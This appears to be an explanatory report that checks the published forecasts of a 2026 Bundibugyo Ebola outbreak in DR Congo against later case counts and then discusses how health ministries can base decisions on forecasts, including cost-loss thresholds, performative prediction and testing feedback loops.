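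Within days, laboratories had confirmed cases in Lita and Bambu. When Flowminder updated the report on 4 June, Tchomia and Drodro were the only two of the top ten still without a confirmed case.

The ranking of 29 June used more recent journey data but had the same top three zones. Katwa rose from 16th to 10th, and Makiso Kisangani, in the city of Kisangani, rose from 31st to 22nd. All of the top ten now had confirmed cases. Goma was still only 40th, and Miti Murhesa was 122nd. Flowminder took these misses as a reminder that low-ranked zones are also at risk.

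The report also singled out Kisangani, which had no confirmed case but received travellers from both Ituri and North Kivu. The first case there came shortly afterwards, and by 13 July the surrounding province of Tshopo had four. This is the clearest success of the exercise, because officials had the warning before the first case. But Kisangani was one of nine zones in the top 30 that then had no confirmed cases, and a full evaluation would have to include the other eight.

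A zone's rank can also mislead because the differences between zones are uneven. The average phone spent 1.09 days in Lita, 60 times as long as the 0.018 days it spent in Makiso Kisangani. But the average time fell by only 39% between 22nd and 30th place. A planner who can send teams to 25 zones therefore has little reason to prefer the 25th to the 26th.

On 17 July, Flowminder published a ranking of destinations for phones from three health zones in Kisangani. Fifteen of the top 50 were in Kinshasa province, and several others were along the Congo River.

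### Removing the zones that already had cases

Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #1* (2026) lists seven zones with cases by 18 May. Four of them, Nyankunde, Katwa, Butembo and Goma, were not among the three sources that Flowminder used ten days later. Ranking those four zones would not count as predicting Ebola's arrival, because they already had cases.

The published lists allow a stricter test. On 27 May, 13 zones had confirmed cases, including the three sources. By 24 June there were 33, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, so about 20 zones had their first confirmed case in those four weeks. The May and June rankings share 28 of their top 30 zones, which makes it possible to work out how well the May list predicted the new zones. The result depends slightly on whether Angumu, which entered the top 30 only in June, had a case.

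| Status | Top 30 of the May ranking | All other zones except the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed case by 27 May | 8 | 2 |
| First confirmed case in the next four weeks | 14 or 15 | 5 or 6 |
| No confirmed case | 7 or 8 | About 480 |

About two thirds of the 22 unaffected zones in the top 30 had a confirmed case within a month. A random choice of 22 unaffected zones would have included about one such zone.

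However, chance is an easy baseline to beat, and 23 of the top 30 zones were in Ituri itself. A forecaster who simply listed the province's other 33 zones would have included at most 20 affected zones, or 61% of the list, because at least ten of the 33 zones with cases in late June were outside Ituri. Flowminder's top 30 contained 22 or 23 affected zones, at least 73%. The phone data evidently added something to a map of the provinces, but much of the success came from the virus staying close to where it started. Flowminder's reports do not include a ranking by travel time, which would have been a harder test.

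The virus also arrives in a zone before the first case there is confirmed, because the incubation period averages about ten days and the patient then still needs a test. Zomahoun and colleagues counted 125 confirmed cases on 27 May and 378 on 2 June, a rise too fast to come from new infections alone. Many of the zones that seemed to confirm the ranking in the 4 June update must have had infected residents before the ranking was first published. In those zones, the ranking was closer to a nowcast of where undetected patients already were. Responders need nowcasts too, but making one is easier than predicting where the virus will go next month.

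The ranking may also have led to more testing in the top zones, including Lita. However, cases could go undetected in a zone that nobody checked. *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from the European society for clinical microbiology (ESCMID), described the geography of transmission as still uncertain in late August, because many patients had no known link to an earlier case. Some of the seven or eight apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct. The number of tests in each zone would help to settle this, since 200 negative results are much stronger evidence than two that the virus is absent.

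The excluded zones, such as Mangala, can't count as hits or false alarms. Relying on a single operator probably mattered less in Ituri than elsewhere, because Vodacom is the market leader there.

In the May ranking, the zones below 30th place together accounted for only about 7% of the appearances, but they had roughly a quarter of the new arrivals in June. This does not show that the ranking was wrong, because a busy destination such as Lita can be newly affected only once, however many infected people go there. As the outbreak exports more infections, a growing share of the newly affected zones will be places that few people visit. Misses such as Goma and Miti Murhesa are therefore to be expected, and no ranking of this sort could identify which of several hundred rarely visited zones would be affected next.

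The North Kivu ranking from June is much harder to interpret. Flowminder found confirmed cases in 14 of the top 30 zones and 8 of the next 30. Three of the 14 were Bunia, Rwampara and Mongbwalu, where the outbreak had been known from the start. All eight in the lower group were also in Ituri. Travel from North Kivu is very unlikely to have caused all of those outbreaks. Flowminder's analysts warned against treating the ranking as a direct measure of risk.

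### Travel in March, cases in May

Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the spread up to 1 June in *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*, a larger study published in *Science* on 12 November. They combined individual case and test records with travel times, access to healthcare, population characteristics and phone data on movement. Between 10 May and 1 June, the number of health zones with cases rose by 12, and the number of smaller health areas by 49. They estimated that cases doubled about every ten days, far more slowly than the early laboratory counts had suggested.

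The movement data came from March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak. This makes them a good choice for a test, because they can't reflect people fleeing the virus or avoiding infected towns, and they were early enough to have been useful on the day the outbreak was declared. According to Gavi, the researchers believe running the analysis on 15 May could have given health authorities valuable time to prepare.

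Movement alone separated the zones that reported infections from those that did not. Moritz Kraemer and Samuel Scarpino, two of the senior authors, said that movement data "predicted almost perfectly where this virus would appear next". CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota quoted them in *Human travel drove Ebola spread in DR Congo, outbreak reconstruction suggests*.

"Very useful" seems a safer description than "almost perfect", because the analysis covers only three weeks of a single outbreak. The researchers did it after they knew which zones had cases, and only about a dozen zones were newly affected. If a method correctly picked 10 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 52% to 98%. Goma and Miti Murhesa both had confirmed cases before 1 June but were far down Flowminder's list.

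A destination's population did not predict whether it would report infections. Akilimali told Gavi that the signal comes from the connections between places, not their size. Kinshasa is by far the country's largest city, but its highest zone in Flowminder's May ranking was only 50th, with 0.13% of the phones, so a forecaster who relied on population would have sent tests there, to the wrong end of the country.

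Population data may still be useful for arrival forecasts despite this finding, which may partly reflect how officials drew health zone boundaries. Congo divides its cities into many health zones, more than 30 in Kinshasa, so the population of one zone is a poor guide to the size of the city around it. The finding is still a reason for caution with gravity models, which will rank distant cities above small towns on the road out of Bunia if the exponent on the destination's population is too high.

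The risk fell with distance from the three source zones up to about 100 kilometres, then rose slightly between 150 and 200. CIDRAP attributes the rise to travel along established routes, followed by local spread. Circles drawn around Bunia would miss this pattern, but road travel times may capture some of it, which could be why the public travel-time data also did well in the study. A health ministry can calculate travel times on the day it declares an outbreak, but Flowminder's first ranking took 13 days. It makes sense to start with travel times and revise the list when phone data arrive.

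The case records were also incomplete. The earliest known patient fell ill on 25 April, but a sample from a suspected patient on 9 April had given an invalid result, perhaps because it contained too little blood or was damaged on the way to the laboratory. Among patients who fell ill before 13 May, 54% of tests were positive, compared with about 36% later, when teams were testing more widely. Women made up 59% of the confirmed cases with complete records. If fewer women than men own phones, as in Bangladesh, the movement data represent women, the group most at risk, less well than men. The ranking still seems to have been accurate, presumably because men and women use the same roads.

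### Epistorm's destinations and later cases

Epistorm simulated journeys using airline and commuting data rather than phone data. Its first assessment, dated 18 May, treated Ituri as the source and ranked Beni first among the places the virus might reach. Beni had no confirmed cases at the time, but cases there were rising by late June. The arrival forecast was correct but not difficult, because Beni lies on the road from Bunia to Butembo, and Butembo already had cases.

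The group also said that Uganda's first imported case directly validated its model, but the model had not predicted that case. The patient sought treatment in Hoima, in western Uganda, and then entered a hospital in Kampala on 11 May, a week before the assessment. The model may also have matched the case for the wrong reason, because it ignores travel for medical care, which had brought all the imported patients in Kim and colleagues' study to Uganda.

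The choice of source locations changed the results. With Ituri as the only source, every destination outside the immediate region had less than 1% of the risk. Four days later, with North Kivu and Kampala added as sources, Epistorm gave Kigali, the Rwandan capital, 17% of the risk and Bukavu 15%. Kampala has an international airport, so treating it as a source makes distant cities look much more exposed. Yet Uganda had only five confirmed cases then, and its outbreak ended with 20. A forecaster should at least weight each source by its estimated number of infections.

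In June, the group published a list of destinations abroad. Later accounts of the outbreak show which countries had cases.

| Country | Share of exported cases in Epistorm's list of 4 June | Cases in later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 45.3% | None |
| South Sudan | 23.4% | None |
| Kenya | 10.4% | From October |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.5% | None |
| All others together | 16.4% | France, Germany, Nigeria |

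If these four exports were independent and Epistorm's percentages were right, there was only about a 1% chance that none would go to Tanzania or South Sudan, which would count against the model. But the French and German cases are hard to include in this test because ordinary travel data do not cover journeys that happen because of an outbreak. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* describes the French case as someone returning from a humanitarian mission, and *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* mentions infected health workers whom responders had evacuated to Germany. With only Kenya and Nigeria, the chance is about 10%, which is not enough to reject the forecast.

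A hospital in France is also more likely to detect an imported case than a clinic in South Sudan. By October, the outbreak was more than 20 times as large as when the group made the list. Kenya's 10.4% could easily have been read as reassuring, although Epistorm had warned that the figures were relative risks. By November, Kenya had recorded at least eight patients, seven of whom survived.

### CDC's scenarios and the reported counts

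CDC's scenarios ran to 22 August. Counts from a few days before and after suggest about 5,500 confirmed cases on that date. The simulations included all infections, so comparing them with confirmed cases depends on how many infections surveillance missed.

| Share of infections that laboratories confirmed | Implied infections by 22 August |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18,300 |
| 40% | 13,800 |
| Two thirds | 8,300 |

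In the scenarios with 50 early deaths, most simulated outbreaks reached 20,000 cases at 20% isolation, and nearly all stayed below 10,000 at 70%. If 30–40% of cases were detected, as experts believed in August, the real outbreak was smaller than most of the 20% isolation runs and larger than nearly all of the 70% runs. If two thirds were detected, as the later death count suggests, its size fits the 70% runs well. The outcome therefore fell within the range of scenarios that Mooring and colleagues simulated, but the case count alone can't show which scenario was closest.

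The limits of extrapolation are clearer in the months after August. The figures below come from WHO and national reports, except those for 9 August, which come from *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*, and the last count of health zones, which comes from CIDRAP.

| Date | Confirmed cases | New cases per day since the previous row | Health zones with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
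| 27 May | 125 | | 13 |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 31 | 33 |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 54 | 45 |
| 9 August | 4,381 | 89 | |
| 26 August | 5,815 | 84 | About 60 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 70 | 67 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 62 | |

Exponential growth stopped in the summer. In the three weeks before 14 July, confirmed cases had a doubling time of 19 days. A forecaster who extended that trend to 2 December would have predicted more than 350,000 confirmed cases. One who assumed that the daily number of new cases would stay at 54 would have predicted about 9,600, which is 23% too low. But the same method applied on 24 June, when there were 31 new cases a day, would have predicted about 6,000, less than half the actual number.

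The flat daily count could mean that control measures had brought the reproduction number close to 1, or that laboratories had again reached full capacity. In either case, a model trained on these numbers would predict that the count would continue to be flat.

Anyone scoring a projection also has to check the date of the data. *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak surpasses 5,700 cases without a validated vaccine* (Shroff, 2026), published on 4 September, gave a total of 5,794 cases. WHO's count for 26 August was higher, so the article's figure was already more than a week old.

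It is too early to give the longer projections a final score. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* uses the first 61 national situation reports. Report 42 covered 25 June, so the data end around 14 July and the six-month projections run to about the middle of January 2027. "Decelerating growth" means that the percentage increase was falling, but the number of new cases per day kept rising until August. On 1 December, Cara (2026), in *Ebola : une nouvelle modélisation de l’épidémie*, announced a French model of the risk that the virus will spread to other African countries. The model's predictions are too recent to test.

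The outbreak spread to new zones much more slowly as it went on. About 20 zones had their first confirmed case in the four weeks to 24 June, but only about seven did in the twelve weeks to mid-November. When Flowminder published its first ranking, the outbreak had confirmed cases in 13 of the 67 zones it eventually reached. When the improved version came out on 29 June, about half of the 67 had confirmed cases.

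## Deciding what to do with a forecast

A forecast matters to a health ministry only if it could change a decision, so it makes sense to identify that decision first. For example, the invented town C has a 26% chance of receiving an infectious visitor within 30 days, based on its travel links, and the ministry must decide whether to send its mobile laboratory there before anyone falls ill.

### Comparing the risk with the cost

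Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such choices, the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, credits it to papers by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977:

act if the probability of the event > C / L

C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent. If sending the laboratory costs $20,000 and would prevent $200,000 of later losses, the threshold, C/L, is 10%. At a risk of 26%, sending it prevents an average loss of $52,000, so it is worth sending. At 5%, which was town C's risk if the same 20 traders made every trip, it prevents $10,000 on average, less than the cost of sending it, and the ministry should keep it for another town.

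L includes only the loss that the action can prevent. An outbreak might cost a million dollars, but if setting up a laboratory early would save a fifth of that, L is $200,000. The probability also has to be for the event that causes the loss, here an outbreak rather than an introduction. If half of all introductions die out, town C's risk of an outbreak is about 14%, which still justifies the laboratory but leaves much less room for error.

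A false alarm can cost more than the transport bill. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, give a more general threshold based on the costs of four outcomes:

threshold = (false alarm − correct wait) / (false alarm + missed action − correct action − correct wait)

Here a false alarm costs $20,000, correctly waiting costs nothing, failing to act when needed costs $200,000 and correctly acting costs $20,000, so the threshold is again 10%. If a needless deployment also costs $10,000 in lost public trust, the threshold rises to 14.3%. That is just above the 13.9% risk of an outbreak, so the ministry would wait.

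Officials seldom know these costs precisely. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* tested a range of cost-to-loss ratios because it had no figures for either. If the avoidable loss in town C is between $100,000 and $400,000, the basic threshold is between 5% and 20%. A 26% risk of loss justifies the laboratory at every value in that range, so a more exact costing would not change the decision.

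The threshold for acting is lower when the action is cheaper. Bajrai and Azhar (2026), in *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*, recommend starting cheap, reversible preparations when the evidence is weak, but waiting for stronger evidence before taking disruptive measures. The costs below are invented.

| Action in town C | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold | Risk of 5% | Risk of 26% |
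|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check test stocks and train two nurses | $500 | $50,000 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Send the laboratory | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10% | Wait | Act |
| Close the market for a month | $150,000 | $300,000 | 50% | Wait | Wait |

Flowminder's May ranking gave no probabilities to compare with these thresholds, but we can estimate them from the cases that followed. About two thirds of the unaffected zones in the top 30 had a confirmed case within four weeks, compared with about 1% of the rest. With a threshold of 10%, the ministry should have sent laboratories to the first group and not the second. By autumn, the virus was reaching only two or three new zones a month, so the probabilities for the same ranks were far lower.

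### When the numbers mislead

The rule works only if the forecast is calibrated. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users as taking a probability "at face value" when they compare it with their threshold without checking its reliability. This can lead them to the wrong choice. The table shows what that mistake would cost across 100 towns with the same forecast.

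| Forecast risk | Towns actually affected | Choice at face value | Cost of that choice | Cost of the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 8 | Send laboratories | $2.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 5% | 15 | Send none | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |

Missing cases and late reports harm decisions to start a measure more than decisions to end one. Suppose officials mean to act when infections reach 100 a day, infections double every ten days, and surveillance records half of them, ten days late. Reports then reach 100 a day 20 days after infections do, ten because of the missing cases and ten because of the delay. If infections later halve every ten days, reports fall below 100 on the same day as infections, because the missing cases shift the date ten days earlier and the delay shifts it ten days later. In simulations of COVID-19, Parag and colleagues found that the average lag was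 more than six times as long for growing epidemics as for shrinking ones, which they see as a possible justification for acting early.

### Dividing a limited supply

Many decisions are about how much to send rather than whether to act. When each unit costs C and each unmet need causes a loss of L, the best amount is the 1 − C/L quantile of forecast demand. For example, if a test kit costs $5 and each missing kit causes a $50 loss, a ministry should stock enough kits to meet the 90th percentile of forecast demand.

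With a fixed supply, the ministry should divide it so that every place has the same forecast probability of running short. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two places whose forecasts are both exponential distributions, one with four times the mean of the other. The place with the higher mean gets eight of the ten available units, and the other gets two. Doubling both means leaves the split unchanged, so forecasts can be badly wrong about total demand and still lead to a good division of supplies.

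The researchers then tested real forecasts of US hospital admissions during the Omicron wave. They imagined 15,000 units of a medical resource, one for each new patient, and used each two-week forecast to divide them among the states. They scored each allocation by counting the patients who went without a unit but would have received one if the planner had had perfect foresight. The COVID-19 hub's ensemble averaged 389 such patients, compared with 464 when the units were divided by population. No individual model did better than dividing by population, and the forecaster with the best weighted interval score came fourth of nine on this test. The allocation was hypothetical and covered one wave, but a ministry that plans to allocate supplies by forecast should first check that this would work better than dividing them by population.

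Forecasts have also informed real allocation decisions. Gerding and colleagues cite their use in planning transfers of ventilators between US states, choosing care sites in Texas and recommending locations for a vaccine trial. Forecasts suit the last use particularly well, because a vaccine trial needs places where many people are about to be exposed. However, the researchers found no study in this literature that explicitly connected how a forecast was scored to how officials used it, so it is hard to say how much the forecasts improved these decisions.

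### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a town has 100 new infections a day, and a modeller forecasts that it will have 800 a day in a month's time if nothing changes. Officials open an isolation centre, growth stops after ten days, and the town ends the month with 200 a day. The forecast would ordinarily be scored as four times too high, although it may have been correct about what would have happened without the centre.

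Economists have debated for almost a century whether a forecast can be accurate when people change their behavior in response to it. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such responses made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that accounts for the response and still comes true. For example, a forecast of 400 infections a day would be correct if it prompted just enough isolation to hold infections at 400.

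Sometimes no forecast probability can be correct once a government acts on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that introduces social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large COVID-19 wave is above 50%. The example assumes that distancing always prevents the wave and that the wave always comes without it. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to no wave, and any other forecast leads to one, so every probability is wrong.

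The United States and Britain took major national action on COVID-19 only after Imperial College London projected millions of deaths without social distancing, according to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*. The epidemic then departed from that worst case, as we should expect when a projection assumes inaction and governments then act. Signs of the disease were also widespread by that time, so the projection was not the only possible reason for acting.

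Individuals respond as well. *Skip the Trip* found that some US air travellers missed flights during the 2009 influenza pandemic, although the median round trip cost about $300. They did not seem to respond to the number of cases, but may have responded to media attention. A modeller who assumes that people become more cautious in proportion to reported cases may therefore get the timing of the response wrong. *Performative paternalism* adds that forecasts of critical care beds can fail because the public follows distancing rules more closely than modellers expected.

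Precautions taken in response to a forecast might explain why it was too high, but not why it was too low. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* notes that COVID-19 case forecasts missed the rapid rise at the start of the winter 2020 wave. Reassuring forecasts could in theory have encouraged people to mix more, but poor forecasting seems a likelier explanation.

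A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and the best remedy is to make a separate forecast for each policy. In Boeken and colleagues' example, forecasts of a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it are both correct. The CDC did this for Ebola, with separate projections for different levels of isolation. This approach works fully only if the forecast affects the outcome through the policy alone. If the forecast also frightens residents into staying at home, the modeller has to include their behaviour in each scenario. Another option is to forecast only a week or two ahead, before new measures have had much effect, but this gives officials less time to prepare.

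Separate forecasts for each policy are also harder to score, because only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked against what happens. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules do not generally reward honest forecasts in this setting. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy might exaggerate the danger of one policy so that the government chooses another with a more predictable result.

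### When testing follows the model

Forecasts also affect the data used to train later models. Suppose a model ranks a district as high-risk, so teams go there, test more people and find cases. Those cases enter the training data, while a district that nobody visited is recorded as having zero cases. After retraining, the model ranks the first district even higher and the second as low-risk.

Suppose a ministry has 200 tests a week for two districts, and 10% of the tests in each district are positive every week. Each week, the ministry moves 40 tests to the district that reported more cases.

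| Week | Tests in East | Tests in West | Cases found in East | Cases found in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Reported cases have risen by two thirds in East and fallen to zero in West, though the epidemic has not changed in either. If infections now start to grow in West, nobody will know until seriously ill patients reach a hospital.

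Giving the model the number of tests would solve part of the problem. It could then learn that positivity was 10% in both districts in the first two weeks, and that West's result in week 3 is missing rather than zero. The ministry also has to keep testing in West. Just 20 tests there would have an 88% chance of finding at least one case.

*A framework for optimizing COVID-19 testing policy* (2020) compares testing only around known clusters to searching under a lamppost, and cites Iceland, which also tested random groups. Chen, Nikpey and colleagues (2023) proved in *Containing a spread through sequential learning* that, for a simplified network, testing only where infection seems likely can be arbitrarily bad if the initial beliefs are wrong, while adding random tests can contain the spread. In their simulations, wider testing helped more when intervention started later, as it did with the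 virus in Ituri.

Random testing is expensive. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* calculated how many farms inspectors would have to visit after an animal epidemic to have a 95% chance of detecting any remaining disease. They would need 945 visits if they chose farms at random, but only 184 if they knew each farm's risk perfectly. Targeting high-risk farms was still more efficient than random selection when inspectors knew the risk for only a fifth of the farms. Most tests should therefore go to places where the forecast shows high risk, with a smaller share reserved for other places.

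Xiao, Presanis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity*, compare several ways of choosing those other places. One favours places that teams have not visited recently. If Congo tested in 50 random health zones each week, about 36% of the 519 zones would have had no visit after ten weeks, so taking past visits into account is useful. Another method favours places on the edge of an outbreak:

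frontier score = (neighbours' average risk − own risk) × neighbours' average risk

The score is zero if a zone's own risk is at least as high as its neighbours'. A zone with a risk of 0.1 whose neighbours average 0.8 scores 0.56, while one with a risk of 0.9 and the same neighbours scores zero, because teams already go there under the ordinary ranking.

In the researchers' simulations, their adaptive methods detected outbreaks better than random testing or fixed sentinel sites, which test every week regardless of the forecast. The frontier methods detected more outbreaks than sampling in proportion to risk alone, and detected them sooner. Sentinel sites are still useful for measuring trends, because their results are comparable from week to week. The frontier scores use bordering places, so they could miss a jump to a distant city such as Goma. Defining neighbours by travel flows might help.

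The modeller can also correct for uneven sampling by weighting each result by 1 divided by the probability of testing in that zone. Suppose 10 high-risk zones have a positivity of 20% and teams have an 80% chance of visiting each, while 90 other zones have a positivity of 2% and a 10% chance of a visit. The average across visited zones would be about 10.5%, but weighting would bring it to the true average of 3.8%. Xiao and colleagues found that weighting reduced bias for some of their methods but not all. Weighting cannot correct for zones that have no chance of being visited.

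### Unequal accuracy

*Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 36 models for 3,067 counties. After adjustment for age, chronic illness and state, the square root of the error per resident was 6.5% higher in rural counties and small towns than in large metropolitan areas, and 2.7% higher in small and medium-sized cities. The gaps in the error itself are probably about twice as large.

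The audit also reports that errors were 21.6% higher for Hispanic populations, 2.4% lower for Black populations and 48.5% lower for Asian populations than for White ones. It describes each figure as the effect of a one-percentage-point increase in a group's share of the population. That cannot be right, because a county with ten points more Hispanic residents would then have seven times the error. More plausibly, each figure is the difference between a county made up entirely of one group and an entirely White one, in which case ten points more Hispanic residents would raise the error by about 2%.

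Abrar and colleagues suggest that limited testing in rural and Latino communities may have contributed to larger forecast errors, along with movement data that underrepresent older and Black people, which about half the models used. Another possible reason is that places with more cases per resident tend to have larger errors per resident. The audit compared forecasts with reported cases, so a forecast could appear accurate in a county where hardly anyone was tested.

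The researchers warn that these differences could misdirect hospital beds, but did not measure any effect on allocation. The earlier calculation of how SafeGraph's data would misdirect masks was also hypothetical. Suppose two districts each have 100 patients, but surveillance finds 60 in one and 30 in the other. Dividing 90 beds in proportion to reported cases would leave 40 patients without a bed in the first district and 70 in the second. A perfect forecast of reported cases would produce the same result. Correcting first for the share of cases that surveillance detects in each district would give each 45 beds.

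The cost-loss rule can add its own bias. If the ministry measures losses as lost earnings, an outbreak in a poor district looks cheaper, so the district needs a higher forecast risk to get help. Measuring losses in deaths or infections avoids this bias. A remote town may gain more from a mobile laboratory than a city that already has one. If the avoidable loss in the town is $400,000 instead of $200,000, the risk threshold for acting falls from 10% to 5%.

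### Signing off and withdrawing a forecast

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes tools that gather outbreak information faster than manual review but need human oversight before real-world use. That oversight should consist of specific checks. A data manager can confirm that the tests, case definitions and district boundaries have not changed and that the map does not identify a patient. An epidemiologist who knows the area can compare the forecast with what clinics are seeing. The official who controls the budget can then apply a threshold that the ministry wrote down before anyone saw the forecast.

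Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to use a forecast merely to justify a decision already made. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) quotes an interviewee who knew of vaccination advocates willing to use any forecast of widespread disease, however ill-founded. This is one person's account, but a ministry seeking money for its response could face the same temptation.

A wrong forecast does less harm if it only prompts an investigation. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office says that forecasting models help with checking unexplained deaths and rumours of illness. Koua also says that epidemic intelligence, which includes scanning news and social media, has cut the time needed to detect outbreaks from seven days to two. Even so, the outbreak in Ituri was detected late.

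A published forecast should state the event, the place, the period and the probability, such as a one-in-four chance that an infectious person will visit town C within 30 days. Chart design also affects how people judge risk. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 2,549 people the same death data in 34 formats. Charts of cumulative deaths consistently made people think the risk was higher. Cumulative totals can't fall, so weekly figures are a better guide to whether an outbreak is slowing.

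The ministry should also decide in advance when to withdraw a forecast. One reason to do so is a change in the data. When Congo stopped reporting suspected cases after 27 May, any forecast of suspected and confirmed cases combined should have stopped until its developers had rebuilt it. Another reason is repeated misses. If 80% ranges are reliable and the weeks are independent, the chance that at least five of eight weekly ranges miss the outcome is only about 1%. Misses tend to cluster in real epidemics, so five or more should lead to a review before any withdrawal. The reviewers should check whether the ranges missed because the forecast was wrong or because people acted on its warning.

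A rule that suspended a forecast after eight consecutive overestimates would have stopped Google Flu Trends by September 2013, more than a year before Google did. Officials could then have gone back to projections from CDC reports, which were more accurate. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, so it must have done so at least 12 weeks in a row. An unbiased forecast would be too high eight weeks in a row only 0.4% of the time if the weeks were independent. A withdrawn forecast should stay in a public archive, with the date and reason for its withdrawal, so other researchers can still score it.
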